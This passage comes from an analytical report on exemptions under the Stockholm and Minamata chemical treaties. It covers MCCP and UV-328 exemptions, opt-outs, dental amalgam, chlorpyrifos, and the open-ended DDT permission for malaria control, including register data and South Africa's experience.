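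The lapse of a registration may change very little if the party registered as a precaution, and the reasons parties gave suggest that some did. Argentina registered for PFOA in implantable medical devices although its health ministry did not know whether any such devices contained it. It also registered for PFOA fire-fighting foam in case old foam turned up, while stating that the foam did not appear to be imported or used. Viet Nam was still compiling its inventory of PFOS when it registered for all twelve uses. Zambia registered for endosulfan on a long list of crops, and explained that it would go back to the insecticide if pests became resistant to the alternatives.

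Other entries covered large uses. Mexico was producing 6,800 tonnes of pentachlorophenol a year, almost all of it for utility poles in the United States, until its exemption expired in December 2021. Viet Nam estimated that it used 15,000 tonnes of short-chain chlorinated paraffins a year in rubber, paint, leather and other goods, and its exemption expired in 2023. Declining use can explain the whole record only if these uses were declining too, and each government supplied only one estimate, which cannot show a trend.

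Costa Rica and Guatemala both registered to use endosulfan on coffee against the coffee berry borer, a small beetle that damages the beans, which allows a rare comparison. Costa Rica registered 66,000 kilograms a year and asked for only two years, so that growers could change their methods and companies could register new products. Guatemala described endosulfan as the only product that controlled the beetle. It calculated that its coffee farms needed 127,075 litres a year, after sampling, biological control and other measures had cut the requirement by 75 per cent.

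Costa Rica's exemption ended in October 2014 and Guatemala's in December 2019. Guatemala did not ask for an extension, although it had made one of the most detailed cases for need in the register. Either its growers found an alternative that worked or it had overstated its need. Costa Rica's earlier exit makes both explanations plausible and shows why a country's statement of need at registration is weak evidence of how long it will need the chemical.

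The count also leaves out many of the hardest uses, because negotiators gave them later dates. The Stockholm Convention's *Register of Specific Exemptions* lists five parties that may recycle articles containing one group of older brominated flame retardants until 2030, and six that may do so for a related group. Each year, Japan alone recycles about 108,000 tonnes of appliance plastic that might contain them. The exemptions for decabromodiphenyl ether in vehicle and aircraft parts can run longer, and replacement parts containing UV-328 may stay legal until 2044. A government with a stronger objection can decline to be bound by a new listing, and then it never appears in the register of exemptions.

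The exemptions that have already reached their end dates were therefore probably easier to end than those that remain. The flame-retardant recycling exemptions, South Korea's foam extensions, the three countries' extended mercury exemptions and the first chlor-alkali exemptions are all due to expire by the end of 2030. Of these, the treaties allow a further extension only for the foam and the chlor-alkali plants.

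## Keeping a banned use without an extension

A government can keep using a banned chemical for more than five years without asking for an extension. The parties may have written a later end date into the chemical's listing, or may amend the listing afterwards to add a use. A government can also refuse to be bound by the listing, and some bans contain exceptions with no end date. Banned uses therefore continue for longer than one would infer from the small number of extension requests.

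### Later dates in the listing

The five-year limit in Article 4 of the Stockholm Convention is a default. The annexes are part of the treaty, so when the parties amend one to list a chemical, they can give a particular exemption its own end date, which replaces the default. Each party still has to register for the exemption, but if that date is later, it can keep the exemption until then without a COP decision to extend it.

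IPEN's *Quick Views for the Conferences of the Parties* (2025) reads Article 4 more strictly, arguing that no exemption should run for more than five years from the outset and that the COP should schedule an evaluation before any exemption continues past that point. This is a fair reading of what the drafters intended, but the COP has been setting later expiry dates since 2009.

Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins (MCCPs) received the longest list of late expiry dates so far, in 2025. Manufacturers use them to make plastics flexible and flame-resistant, and as additives in metalworking fluids. South Africa's Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment's *Informing the industry, interested, and affected parties about the specific exemptions available* (2026) reproduces the new annex text.

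| Use of MCCPs | Latest end | Review required by the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Metalworking fluids for heavy-duty industrial processes | 2036 | None |
| Replacement parts for vehicles, machinery, medical devices, aerospace and defence | End of the article's service life or 2041, whichever is earlier | None |
| Smoke, light and sound devices in ammunition; heat-protective coatings for space and defence equipment | 2041 | At COP-15 and every second meeting after that |
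| Coatings and paint for repairing space and defence equipment | End of the equipment's service life | By 2041 |

The remaining MCCP exemptions, such as those for flexible PVC cables and for conveyor belts in coal mines, have no special expiry date, so they fall under the five-year rule and will end no earlier than mid-2031. A party that wanted to keep one until 2041 would need about two extensions in a row.

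A late expiry date is easiest to justify for repairs. An aircraft built with MCCP sealants will need compatible parts for decades, and governments know this in advance, so repeated extension requests would add paperwork but little information. A late date is harder to justify for ammunition and coatings that factories will continue to produce, because nobody in 2025 could know which substitutes would be ready by 2035. The COP will review those two uses, but the exemptions continue unless the parties agree to end them.

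The parties also bargained over the dates. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) sought extra exemptions for defence and aerospace until 2041, and until 2046 for spare parts, because companies in those sectors had said they needed them. The COP agreed to 2041 for most of these uses, but the exemption for repair coatings has no fixed end date, since the annex requires only a review by 2041.

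Some MCCPs may fall outside the ban even without an exemption. Annex A does not cover unintentional traces of a listed chemical, and under the new text a mixture qualifies for that rule unless it contains more than 3 per cent MCCPs. IPEN had wanted a limit of 1 per cent. COP-14 will review the limit with the aim of lowering it.

A government can ask its industry for more than the treaty requires. In February 2026 South Africa's Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment gave companies 30 days to say which exemptions they wanted and give evidence of why they could not use safer alternatives. It planned to register any exemptions only after reviewing the replies.

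### Recycled plastics and a pharmaceutical ingredient

The recycling exemption for older brominated flame retardants lasts until 2030. The parties listed these chemicals in 2009, so under the ordinary rule it would have expired in 2015. Recycling keeps plastic out of landfills and incinerators, but it also carries the flame retardants into new products, and the listing did not require anyone to label those products.

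A 2025 report to the COP examined the results and, according to IPEN, found that developing countries had accumulated large stocks of articles containing the flame retardants, mainly through past and continuing exports. The chemicals had also become widespread in recycled plastics, as had decabromodiphenyl ether, a related flame retardant for which the parties had never allowed recycling. A recycler who cannot tell which plastic contains which chemical will mix permitted and forbidden material.

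The COP responded by encouraging registered parties to stop as soon as possible. It also scheduled an evaluation of progress for COP-14, probably in 2029, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. By then the exemption will have about a year left, so the findings will probably influence waste handling more than the decision on when to stop recycling.

A much narrower exemption lets registered parties use perfluorooctyl iodide, a chemical related to PFOA, to make perfluorooctyl bromide, a pharmaceutical ingredient. Part X of Annex A ends this exemption in 2036 at the latest and requires the COP to review it at COP-13 and at every second meeting after that.

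That review is under way. The Stockholm Convention COP invited each registered party to justify its need by 1 December 2025. It also asked parties and observers for information on production, alternatives and control measures. The secretariat had until the end of January 2026 to compile the replies for POPRC. The committee scheduled the review for its meeting of 21 to 25 September 2026, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Twenty-second meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*, and will report to COP-13 in 2027.

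The registered parties have to supply much the same evidence as for an extension, but weak evidence puts their exemption at less risk. South Korea's exemption for fire-fighting foam would have lapsed if it had failed to persuade the COP, whereas the exemption for the pharmaceutical ingredient continues until 2036 if the COP cannot agree.

### Reopening the listing of UV-328

Researchers have linked UV-328, the ultraviolet filter for plastics, to liver and kidney damage in animals. When the parties listed it in 2023, they allowed exemptions for several uses, including vehicle parts, industrial coatings and photographic paper, but none for aircraft. During POPRC's review, an airline industry association had told the committee that companies were already switching to alternatives for water-sealing tapes and adhesives.

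The association was wrong. After the listing, companies found UV-328 in tapes and adhesives used in nearly 4,000 planes destined for more than 60 countries. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that each plane contained only 8 or 9 grams, which comes to less than 40 kilograms in total. But Annex A sets no minimum quantity for deliberate uses, so a country that took delivery of one of these planes might breach the convention.

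The parties could not solve this with an extension because no aircraft exemption existed. Adding one required an amendment to Annex A. Ethiopia proposed a five-year exemption for water-seal tape and for polyurethane and polyamide adhesives in specified aircraft systems. The COP had never before reopened a listing to add a use.

The European Commission recommended supporting the proposal if specific information justified it. It explained that the need had been unknown in 2023, that finding alternatives would take time, and that the parts concerned last a long time. It also wanted the exemption to be as short as possible. Trinidad and Tobago pointed to the precarious position of the aviation industry, and Chile argued that environmental law must be able to adapt.

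Opponents were more concerned about the precedent than about the aircraft use itself. If industry can get an exemption after a listing, it has less reason to give POPRC full information beforehand. IPEN argued that no listing would ever look final, and that companies that had already paid for safer alternatives would be at a disadvantage. Delegates in the negotiating group raised similar worries, including that companies might use late requests to gain an edge over competitors.

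Krishnamurthy (2025), in *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical*, interviewed Giulia Carlini, an attorney at the non-profit Center for International Environmental Law (CIEL). Carlini said she would not blame Ethiopia, because airlines with larger economic interests appeared to have played a role in the request.

Critics also disputed the need for UV-328. In a submission with Alaska Community Action on Toxics, IPEN (2025) noted that no company had applied for permission to keep using it in the European Economic Area before its use there had to stop in November 2023. POPRC had also identified several alternatives on the market. This is good evidence that European manufacturers could do without the chemical. It is weaker evidence about the planes, because European authorisation rules do not cover chemicals inside imported goods, and using a substitute in new tape does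 not remove the old tape from finished aircraft.

On 9 May 2025 the COP adopted the exemption, with an end date of 31 December 2030 "in any case". That wording appears to rule out an extension under Article 4. The exemption covers use only, so nobody may produce UV-328 for it. The parties recorded their understanding that the situation was extraordinary and involved small quantities. They also asked every party that relies on the exemption to report each year on how much UV-328 it uses, where, and its progress towards stopping.

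The exemption is nevertheless broader than the one Ethiopia had proposed, because it includes polyurethane coatings. According to IPEN's press release from the meeting, *유해 플라스틱 화학 물질 금지에 대한 국가 간 합의*, delegates added the coatings behind closed doors without a documented explanation. IPEN estimated that this could increase the use of UV-328 by 200 times what industry had originally requested, but it did not show its calculation. If IPEN started from the amount in the 4,000 planes, the total would be about seven tonnes.

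The exemption also covers aircraft that manufacturers had not yet built or sold. Limiting it to aircraft already built or sold would have solved most of the delivery problem and kept manufacturers under pressure to change their materials for new planes.

To discourage repetition, the COP "strongly urges" parties not to use the amendment procedure to add exemptions once POPRC and the COP have considered a chemical. This is a political request with no legal force, and the procedure remains open. But a future applicant would still need a government to sponsor it and would have to explain why its case was as unusual as this one.

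The COP also asked POPRC to assess the annual reports and other information in time for COP-13. The published overview of the committee's September 2026 meeting mentions the pharmaceutical ingredient but not UV-328. There may have been little to assess, since the amendment could not take effect before May 2026 and South Africa was still asking companies in February 2026 whether they used the chemical. Little time is left for an assessment, because COP-13 will probably take place alongside the Rotterdam Convention's meeting, which is due to run from 19 to 30 April 2027 according to Down To Earth's *Global chemical review committee adopts guidance on insecticide methyl parathion* (2026).

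### Declining to be bound

Several governments had already dealt with the aircraft problem by opting out of the entire UV-328 listing, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which does not name them.

Article 22 of the Stockholm Convention gives a party one year to reject an amendment, and a party that rejects it can still accept it later.

Some parties chose, under Article 25(4), to be bound by an amendment only if they ratify it. The amendment takes effect for such a party 90 days after it deposits its ratification, which may be years after other parties are bound or may never happen. The same rule applies to amendments that loosen a ban, so if such a party had ratified the UV-328 listing, it would also have to ratify the aircraft exemption before it could rely on it.

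An opt-out is much broader than an exemption. A government that opts out because of aircraft tape must reject the whole listing, so the ban on UV-328 in other products does not apply to it either. It also has no end date to meet and does not have to report annually on its use of the chemical.

A state that is not bound for a particular chemical still faces some trade restrictions. Under Article 3, it counts as a non-party for that chemical, so parties that are bound may export the chemical to it only if it certifies each year how it will use the chemical and commits to certain safeguards. These rules give exporting governments some information, but they do not limit what the importing country makes for itself.

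The one-year limit helps explain why the parties reopened the UV-328 listing. A government that learned about the tape too late to opt out could only support an amendment, refuse the planes or risk being in breach. The amendment came too late to cover any aircraft delivered in 2025. Governments that had opted out early did not have this gap.

If those governments now accept the listing, the aircraft exemption will have brought them under the ban on every other use of UV-328, a considerable gain in exchange for allowing a few grams per plane. None of them promised to accept the listing in the closing statements that Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports.

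### The dentist's exception

The Minamata Convention's ban on dental amalgam, the mixture of mercury and other metals used in fillings, has an exception with no end date. According to the Zero Mercury Working Group, from 2034 parties may not allow anyone to manufacture, import or export amalgam, except where a dentist considers it necessary for a patient's needs.

This exception applies to every party without registration, so Article 6's one-extension rule and ten-year limit do not restrict it. Nobody has to show a national need either. Individual dentists decide whether the use is "necessary", and they may disagree about what that means.

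Leaving some room for clinical judgement is reasonable, because a dentist may meet a patient for whom the other materials are unsuitable, and negotiators cannot list every such case in an annex. But the ban applies to trade, while the exception depends on what happens in the dental surgery. A supplier has to import amalgam before any dentist has examined the patient who might need it, so customs officers cannot tell from a shipment whether it meets the condition.

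A government could narrow the exception by requiring dentists to record their reasons for using amalgam and limiting imports to the quantities those records support. Otherwise, a country where amalgam is cheap and familiar could go on using it much as before.

The parties will review the exception three years after it enters into force. If they count from the date the amendment takes effect, the review will come several years before the ban begins, and they will have no experience of the exception to examine. If they count from 2034, the review will take place in 2037, when they will have some evidence. In either case, the exception remains unless they agree to change it.

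Until 2034, parties that still allow amalgam must take measures, "as appropriate", to disallow it or significantly reduce its use. These interim duties may matter more than the exception, because fewer dentists will judge amalgam necessary if dental schools stop teaching it and insurers stop preferring it.

### What chlorpyrifos shows about both sides

Critics argue that these routes let governments agree to a ban and then continue the banned use. Carlini told Krishnamurthy that claims of having no safer alternative often hide economic interests, and that companies have little incentive to develop substitutes until a rule restricts the harmful chemical.

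Defenders reply that exemptions keep governments bound by the rest of a ban that they might otherwise block or reject. They argue that a ban with exemptions should be compared with the ban that would exist without exemptions, which may have fewer members.

Chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that the parties listed in 2025 with exemptions for many combinations of crop and pest, gives each side some support. According to IPEN, more than 50 countries with a wide range of climates and income levels had already banned it fully or partially. The European Union does not allow it in crop pesticides or biocides. These restrictions make it hard to believe that every requested exemption was necessary.

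But a partial ban may leave in place the uses that are hardest to replace, so the figure of 50 does not show that every crop can be grown without chlorpyrifos. POPRC had considered many of the requested exemptions unnecessary. Some of the requests made during the COP may have been sound, but the negotiators had no good way to tell which ones.

Governments criticise this practice but are slower to give it up. At the close of the meeting, the EU asked parties not to bring new exemptions to the COP after POPRC had finished, but an observer quoted by Earth Negotiations Bulletin recalled that the EU had asked for defence-related exemptions for MCCPs.

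The Rotterdam Convention offers some evidence for the defenders. A few days after the Stockholm listing, its parties considered adding chlorpyrifos to their list, which would only have required exporters to obtain an importing country's informed consent. Many countries supported the proposal, but it failed because Russia objected. The parties to the Stockholm Convention had agreed to stricter controls, and their negotiators could offer exemptions, among other things.

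The comparison is imperfect because Russia argued that chlorpyrifos did not meet the Rotterdam criteria, not that it needed the chemical for a particular crop. The Stockholm parties could also have voted if consensus had failed, as they did on pentachlorophenol in 2015. A vote on a shorter list of exemptions might have produced a stronger ban with a few countries outside it. Whether that would have reduced chlorpyrifos use more depends on how much those countries use.

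Chlorpyrifos also differs from MCCPs in a way that favours the Stockholm system. Its exemptions cover many uses, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of the decision lists no special end dates, so the five-year limit should apply. Registered parties will then have to either stop or ask for an extension and explain why they need each use. Their exemptions will expire no earlier than mid-2031. If COP-15 takes place in spring 2031 as expected, their extension reports will be due in spring 2030. Parties that use MCCPs to make smoke devices for ammunition will not have to file one before 2041.

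## DDT, a permission with no expiry date

Governments have never renewed the permission to use DDT, because it does not expire. South Africa joined the DDT register in November 2004 and still relies on that entry. A specific exemption registered on the same day would have expired in May 2009 unless the COP had extended it. People often describe DDT as a banned chemical whose exemption governments keep renewing, probably because the COP regularly reviews whether countries still need DDT. A finding that they do looks like a renewal, but the permission would continue without it.

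### How Part II of Annex B works

The rules for DDT are in Part II of Annex B. *Alternatives to POPs, Annex B* (2024), a training course from the Green Growth Knowledge Partnership (GGKP), summarises them. All parties must stop producing and using DDT, except those that have notified the secretariat that they intend to produce or use it. The secretariat lists these parties in a public register. A party that later finds it needs DDT notifies the secretariat and joins the register "forthwith", without a vote by the other parties. A party can leave the register at any time by writing to the secretariat.

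A registered party may use DDT only to control insects that carry disease. It must follow the recommendations of the World Health Organization (WHO), and it may use DDT only when it has no "locally safe, effective and affordable alternatives". Because the alternatives must be affordable, a health ministry can accept that a newer insecticide works just as well and still use DDT lawfully if it cannot pay for the newer one.

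In practice, the permission covers indoor residual spraying, in which workers coat the inside walls and ceilings of houses to kill insects that rest there. Van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues explain in *DDT* (2025) that a government must first analyse all the other options and give clear reasons for choosing DDT, which WHO considers a last resort. Nobody outside the country has to approve that analysis before spraying begins.

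Every three years, a party that uses DDT must tell the secretariat and WHO how much it used, under what conditions, and how this fits its plans for controlling disease. The COP must evaluate the continued need for DDT at least every three years, in consultation with WHO. A DDT expert group, which the parties set up in 2005, assesses the evidence every two years and advises the COP.

Part II does not specify what happens if the parties cannot agree on an evaluation. If they adopted none, registered parties could keep spraying DDT under the same conditions. Even if the parties unanimously found that nobody needed DDT, the permission would remain in place until they amended Annex B.

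Such a finding would still put pressure on a country that wanted to keep using DDT. It may spray only if it has no suitable alternative, and other governments could cite the finding as evidence that it has one, though they would have to make that case against the particular country.

### The date that negotiators left out

Governments began negotiating the Stockholm Convention in 1998, and DDT became one of the most contentious subjects. The conservation organisation WWF campaigned to end its production and use worldwide by 2007. Several hundred doctors and scientists, many of them malaria researchers, signed an open letter, organised by the Malaria Foundation International, opposing a ban on DDT for malaria control.

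Amir Attaran and colleagues argued in *Balancing Risks on the Backs of the Poor* (2000) that a DDT ban would protect the environment at the expense of poor people exposed to malaria, because the alternatives cost more and rich countries had not promised to pay the difference. Spraying walls also uses far less DDT than spraying fields, the practice that had caused most of the environmental damage.

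The malaria researchers had the stronger argument in 2000, since nobody could guarantee that substitutes would be ready and affordable by 2007. Supporters of a deadline could reply that companies and donors had little reason to develop substitutes while DDT remained cheap and legal, and that a deadline might have attracted money for research. But if the money had not come, people would have lost their protection from malaria because others had failed to fund the research.

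South Africa's experience strengthened their case. According to *Global trends in the production and use of DDT* (2017), the country stopped using DDT in northern KwaZulu-Natal in 1996 and switched to a pyrethroid, an insecticide of a different class. Malaria cases soon rose sharply. A mosquito species that spreads the disease very efficiently had returned to the area and was resistant to the new insecticide. South Africa went back to DDT, and several neighbouring countries later did the same.

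The text agreed at the final negotiating session, in Johannesburg in December 2000, makes the elimination of DDT a goal but sets no date. Negotiators could have given DDT the ordinary five-year exemption, with extensions for countries that still needed it. But a health ministry would then have needed every other government's consent each time its exemption ran out, and one refusal could have stopped its spraying programme.

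### What the evaluations concluded

No evaluation has ended the permission, but the COP has gradually added programmes to help countries give up DDT and has narrowed its description of who needs it.

| Meeting | What the COP did about DDT |
|---|---|
| COP-1, 2005 | Set up the expert group |
| COP-3, 2007 | Adopted a standard questionnaire for countries that produce or use DDT |
| COP-4, 2009 | Endorsed a Global Alliance to develop alternatives |
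| COP-5, 2011 | Concluded that countries relying on DDT "may need to continue such use" until they had suitable alternatives |
| COP-6, 2013 | Asked for a road map for developing alternatives |
| COP-7, 2015 | Confirmed the continued need |
| COP-10, 2021 | Started consultations with registered countries on how they could stop |
| COP-12, 2025 | Concluded that the need was "justified only in a few specific settings" |

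The parties debated an end date for DDT again in 2011. Africa Fighting Malaria's *AFM Observations on the 5th Conference of Parties of the Stockholm Convention* (dated 2023 online) describes the argument as it happened, but its account is partisan because the group campaigns for DDT spraying. According to the group, Switzerland proposed ending DDT use in 2020, a date the secretariat had already put forward. On the last day, the European Union circulated a milder text under which COP-6 would set a timeline. WHO opposed any timeline, and the African Group and India refused to accept one.

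The COP set a condition instead of a date, concluding that countries might need DDT until "locally appropriate and cost-effective alternatives" were available. That wording covered any country relying on DDT against any insect-borne disease, and it did not specify who would decide when the alternatives were good enough.

Africa Fighting Malaria called the secretariat's 2020 goal illegal and said the convention "excludes" a timeline. This goes too far. Part II sets no date, but it doesn't stop the parties from agreeing on a target, and they could always amend the annex. The group also accused the EU of acting under pressure from anti-insecticide campaigners or the insecticide industry, but offered no evidence. Its complaint that the EU wanted to cut funding for alternatives while demanding a timeline would be serious if true, because countries can only meet a deadline if they can afford the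 substitutes.

A timeline adopted in an ordinary COP decision would not have made DDT use unlawful. It could still have influenced donors and manufacturers, and countries still spraying after the deadline would have had to explain why. Those effects may be why both sides fought over the timeline.

In the following years, the expert group still found that DDT was needed, but in narrower conditions and for particular countries. By its eighth meeting, around 2020, it described the need as indoor spraying against malaria in specific settings. India had used DDT against the sandflies that spread visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, but stopped in 2016. Malaria has since been the only disease countries use DDT against.

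The 2025 conclusion reflects this change. It covers only malaria and presents DDT as justified in a few settings, whereas the 2011 text described a need that any country relying on DDT might have. The annex itself has not changed, so a party that met the conditions could still register to use DDT against sandflies. Because the conclusion does not name the settings, it is hard to use against any particular government.

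Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that many countries, particularly in Africa, told the same meeting that they still needed DDT and could not phase it out by 2025. The treaty contains no such deadline. The COP nevertheless adopted its conclusion on the day it took up the subject, 30 April 2025. Agreement was probably easy because governments that wanted DDT gone could point to the word "only", while those that wanted to keep it lost no legal right.

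The COP also encouraged countries to adopt other products for indoor spraying and newer classes of insecticide-treated bed nets. It asked the secretariat to start assessing how countries could safely dispose of waste from these alternatives, especially worn-out nets. The next evaluation is due at COP-13 in 2027.

### Who is registered

The Stockholm Convention's *Acceptable Purposes* page lists 21 countries that have joined the DDT register since 2004, eight of which have withdrawn.

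| At the end of | Parties in the register |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 3 |
| 2006 | 11 |
| 2010 | 19 |
| 2015 | 16 |
| 2020 | 18 |
| 2023 | 15 |
| 2024 | 13 |

The total was still 13 parties in August 2026. Eleven are African, and the other two are India and the Federated States of Micronesia. The count for earlier years may be slightly off, since *Global trends in the production and use of DDT* gives 17 parties for December 2016, one more than the dates imply.

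Most registered countries do not spray DDT. Only India, South Africa and Zimbabwe used it in 2023, according to van den Berg and colleagues. Namibia and Zambia last reported using it in 2020, Botswana in 2018, Eswatini in 2015 and Eritrea in 2012. Ethiopia stopped around 2009 and banned DDT in 2010, but its register entry still lists it as a producer and user. Senegal and Micronesia have not used it since before 2004, although Micronesia joined the register only in 2020.

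Some governments want to keep DDT available for an emergency. Botswana switched to pyrethroids in 1998, partly because it could not get good-quality DDT and partly because residents complained that DDT stained their walls. It still registered to use DDT in 2004, in case a mosquito that only DDT could kill invaded the country. Mauritius has eliminated malaria but keeps five tonnes of DDT in case the disease returns, and nobody is sure the ageing stock still works.

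A country gains little by staying in the register for this reason, because it can rejoin as soon as it needs DDT. The closing rule in Article 4(9) applies only to specific exemptions, so even if every party left the DDT register, a party that later needed DDT could still join by sending a letter. Governments may stay because they do not know this, because withdrawal needs a policy decision that no ministry has made, or because they want to show that they still consider DDT important.

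The consultations that began in 2022 have helped to remove unused entries from the register. Madagascar, the Marshall Islands, Mozambique, Venezuela and Yemen have all withdrawn since then, but none of them had used DDT since 2015, so their withdrawal did not reduce the amount sprayed. *Collective Action against DDT*, a page from the secretariat of the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions, reports that delegates from ten countries met the expert group in Geneva in June 2024 to plan for controlling disease without DDT. The European Union, which had failed to get a timeline in 2011, helped to pay for this work.

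The register also misses some users. The Gambia used DDT from 2009 to 2011 but never registered. Zimbabwe, now the largest user in Africa, registered only in January 2018, although *Global trends in the production and use of DDT* cites independent evidence that it was using DDT before then. Registering late brought Zimbabwe into line with the treaty, and no other government had to agree.

Reporting has been just as patchy. For 2012 to 2014, only India, Mozambique and South Africa reported using DDT, while independent publications indicated that Botswana, The Gambia, Namibia, Swaziland (now Eswatini) and Zimbabwe also used it. When the COP confirmed the continued need for DDT in 2015, it had official figures from only three of about eight users. A party that does not report on DDT breaches its duty to do so but stays in the register.

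In 2025 the COP adopted a revised questionnaire covering production and use, alternatives, safety, and the capacity of national disease-control programmes. The Stockholm Convention's *DDT Questionnaires* page asked parties to report on 2024 and 2025 by 30 June 2026, in time for the next evaluation.

### How much DDT countries make and use

The amounts of DDT have fallen much further than the number of registered parties. The figures below are in tonnes of active ingredient, which excludes the other materials in the sprayed product.

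| Period | Produced per year | Used per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007, average | 5,144 (2003–2007 only) | 5,388 |
| 2005 | 6,269 | |
| 2008 | | 6,170 |
| 2009 | 3,000–4,000 | 3,441 |
| 2008–2014, average | 3,491 | 3,772 |
| 2023 | 309 | 369 |

Van den Berg and colleagues calculate that DDT use fell by 94 per cent from its 2008 peak to 2023. The figures up to 2008 come from WHO and the later ones from the expert group, so part of the fall between 2008 and 2009 may be due to the change of source. Ethiopia also explains some of it, because it used 1,445 tonnes in 2008 and switched to other insecticides the next year. Measured from 2009, using only the expert group's figures, the fall is still 89 per cent.

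India accounts for most of this decline. It used 84 per cent of the world's DDT between 2001 and 2014 and then cut back steeply. The other countries' combined use has been much smaller but fairly constant in recent years. Zimbabwe averaged 158 tonnes a year from 2018 to 2023 and plans to keep DDT as a last option. South Africa sprays it on mud and unplastered walls in its three malarial provinces and wants to stop when it can afford something else. The global total could therefore level off well above zero after India stops.

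It is hard to say how much the COP's evaluations contributed to the fall in India's DDT use. India's reasons for using less included resistant insects, wider use of treated bed nets and its own policy of giving up DDT. The treaty may have encouraged that policy and helped to bring in funding for substitutes. But the evaluations never required India to use less, and its use fell steeply only after 2015, a decade after the evaluations began.

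Three countries have reported producing DDT since 2003. China made it until 2008 and stopped exporting it in 2010. North Korea reported production up to 2006 and used at least 91 per cent of its DDT in farming and forestry, which the convention does not permit. The country is not in the register. India is now the only known producer. Ethiopia and Namibia also notified the secretariat that they intended to produce DDT, but Ethiopia's plant only processed the chemical into a product for spraying.

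All of India's DDT comes from HIL (India) Limited, a state-owned company. It made DDT at two sites until 2018 and now makes it at one, in Rasayani, Maharashtra. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) records that the company had earlier committed to phasing out production by 2024. In November 2024, India told the expert group that it had stopped producing DDT for its own use in mid-2024 but was still producing it for export. It planned to stop spraying once its usable stocks ran out, possibly in 2025.

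Exports can be large compared with what the world now uses. PSU Watch's *HIL supplies 114.2 MT of DDT to Zambia for Malaria control programme*, an undated report probably from around 2020 or earlier, describes a Zambian order for 307 tonnes of powder. If the whole order was 75 per cent DDT, like the final shipment, it contained about 230 tonnes of DDT, nearly three-quarters of what India produced in 2023. HIL had also recently supplied 20.6 tonnes to South Africa and was sending 129 tonnes to Zimbabwe.

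The remaining users now depend on one HIL factory in India, where the government no longer wants DDT for domestic use. Van den Berg and colleagues write that India needs clear guidance on how long to keep the plant open for other countries. If HIL closes it, South Africa and Zimbabwe will have to rely on their stocks or find a new producer, whatever the COP has concluded about their need. A closure could end the use of DDT sooner than any amendment to Annex B, but the countries affected would have no vote on the timing.

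### The DDT permission that did expire

The specific exemption for making dicofol from DDT expired on 17 May 2009, and no party had asked for an extension. Farmers used dicofol against mites on cotton, fruit and other crops.

China and India continued producing DDT after the expiry by giving notice under the rule for closed-system intermediates. China's notice alone covered roughly as much DDT as the whole world produced each year for disease control between 2009 and 2015. The production figures in the table cover only DDT for disease control, so total production in the 2000s was probably much higher than the table shows.

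Demand for dicofol was shrinking in the meantime. The European Union decided in 2008 not to approve it, and the United States allowed no use after October 2016. China withdrew its notices in 2014, the year it also left the DDT register. The shrinking market may explain why China withdrew, and it probably made it easier to agree on a ban. It does not explain why production ended in India, which renewed its own notice in 2014 and so probably did not expect to abandon the product soon.

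India's permission ended in 2020 because the parties had banned dicofol itself the year before, without exemptions. Neither the 2009 expiry date nor the market had ended the use in India.

By 2020 disease control was using far less DDT than in 2009, even though that permission had no deadline, so it would be wrong to conclude that the permission with an end date worked and the one without it failed. The more important difference was that the parties could ban dicofol as a dangerous chemical in its own right, and farmers had other ways to kill mites. To ban spraying houses with DDT, the parties would have had to decide that every country still using it could protect its people from malaria without it.

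## Is DDT's persistence entrenchment or need?

The argument that DDT use has become entrenched rests on four premises. The first is that safer insecticides and treated bed nets are on sale, and the second is that some countries spray DDT anyway. The third is that the governments that use and make DDT supply much of the evidence for the COP's reviews. The fourth is that nothing forces these governments to change, because the permission has no end date. IPEN's *DDT country based reports* support the first two premises. In them, IPEN's members in countries that still used DDT documented its production, import and use, noted the available alternatives and called for an end to it.

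Defenders of DDT reply that malaria programmes keep it because it works and they can afford it. N'Guessan, Boko and colleagues (2010), in *Control of pyrethroid and DDT-resistant Anopheles gambiae*, called DDT the most cost-effective and longest-lasting insecticide for spraying walls, and described the alternatives as too short-lived or too expensive to sustain. In an answer republished by People's Assembly, a site that monitors South Africa's parliament, the country's government also argued that its main malaria mosquito had become highly resistant to pyrethroids, the usual replacement for DDT. Opponents of a deadline add that a date set years in advance would have led to more deaths, and their best evidence is South Africa's experience.

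### What happened in KwaZulu-Natal

South Africa gave up DDT in 1996 partly because of lobbying. According to the Mail & Guardian (2002), a South African newspaper, the Poison Working Group, a coalition of a wildlife charity and agrochemical companies, led the lobbying. Some of those companies may have hoped to sell the more expensive pyrethroids. But residents also disliked the marks DDT left on their walls, and pyrethroids had seemed to work just as well.

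The country recorded 11,000 malaria cases in 1996, 22,000 in 1997 and 62,000 in 2000. Officials at first thought the rise was a normal fluctuation, because case numbers vary with rainfall. KwaZulu-Natal, the worst-affected province, then made several changes within a year.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Pyrethroids replace DDT |
| 1999 | Researchers identify *Anopheles funestus* mosquitoes resistant to pyrethroids |
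| March 2000 | DDT returns for houses of mud, reed or wood |
| October 2000 | Spraying begins across the border in southern Mozambique |
| January 2001 | A new drug, artemether-lumefantrine, replaces sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine |

The old drug had almost stopped working. *Effect of Artemether-Lumefantrine Policy and Improved Vector Control on Malaria Burden* (Barnes, Durrheim and colleagues, 2005) compared two groups of patients at the same clinic. The old drug cured 11 of 98 patients in 2000, and the new one cured 97 of 98 in 2002. The new drug also reduced transmission. After treatment, 57 per cent of patients given the old drug carried the form of the parasite that infects mosquitoes, compared with 2 per cent of those given the new one.

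At the four clinics and hospitals in the study, outpatient cases fell by 85 per cent and deaths by 89 per cent between 2000 and 2001. By 2003 cases were down 99 per cent. These figures start from the peak of an epidemic, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. But province-wide figures in Duffy and Mutabingwa (2005), *Rolling Back a Malaria Epidemic in South Africa*, imply that cases fell below the 600 or so recorded in 1991–92, a much larger fall than the natural end of a bad season would bring.

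Barnes and colleagues concluded that the effects of spraying and treatment "cannot be accurately apportioned", because the province had deliberately introduced them close together. Two comparisons help a little. In December 2000, a month before the new drug arrived, malaria fell at a time of year when it usually rises, so spraying must have had some effect, though spraying in Mozambique may also have contributed to the decline. In north-western Thailand, where a similar drug was introduced with no change in mosquito control, infections fell by 47 per cent in a year, so the drug probably had a large effect too.

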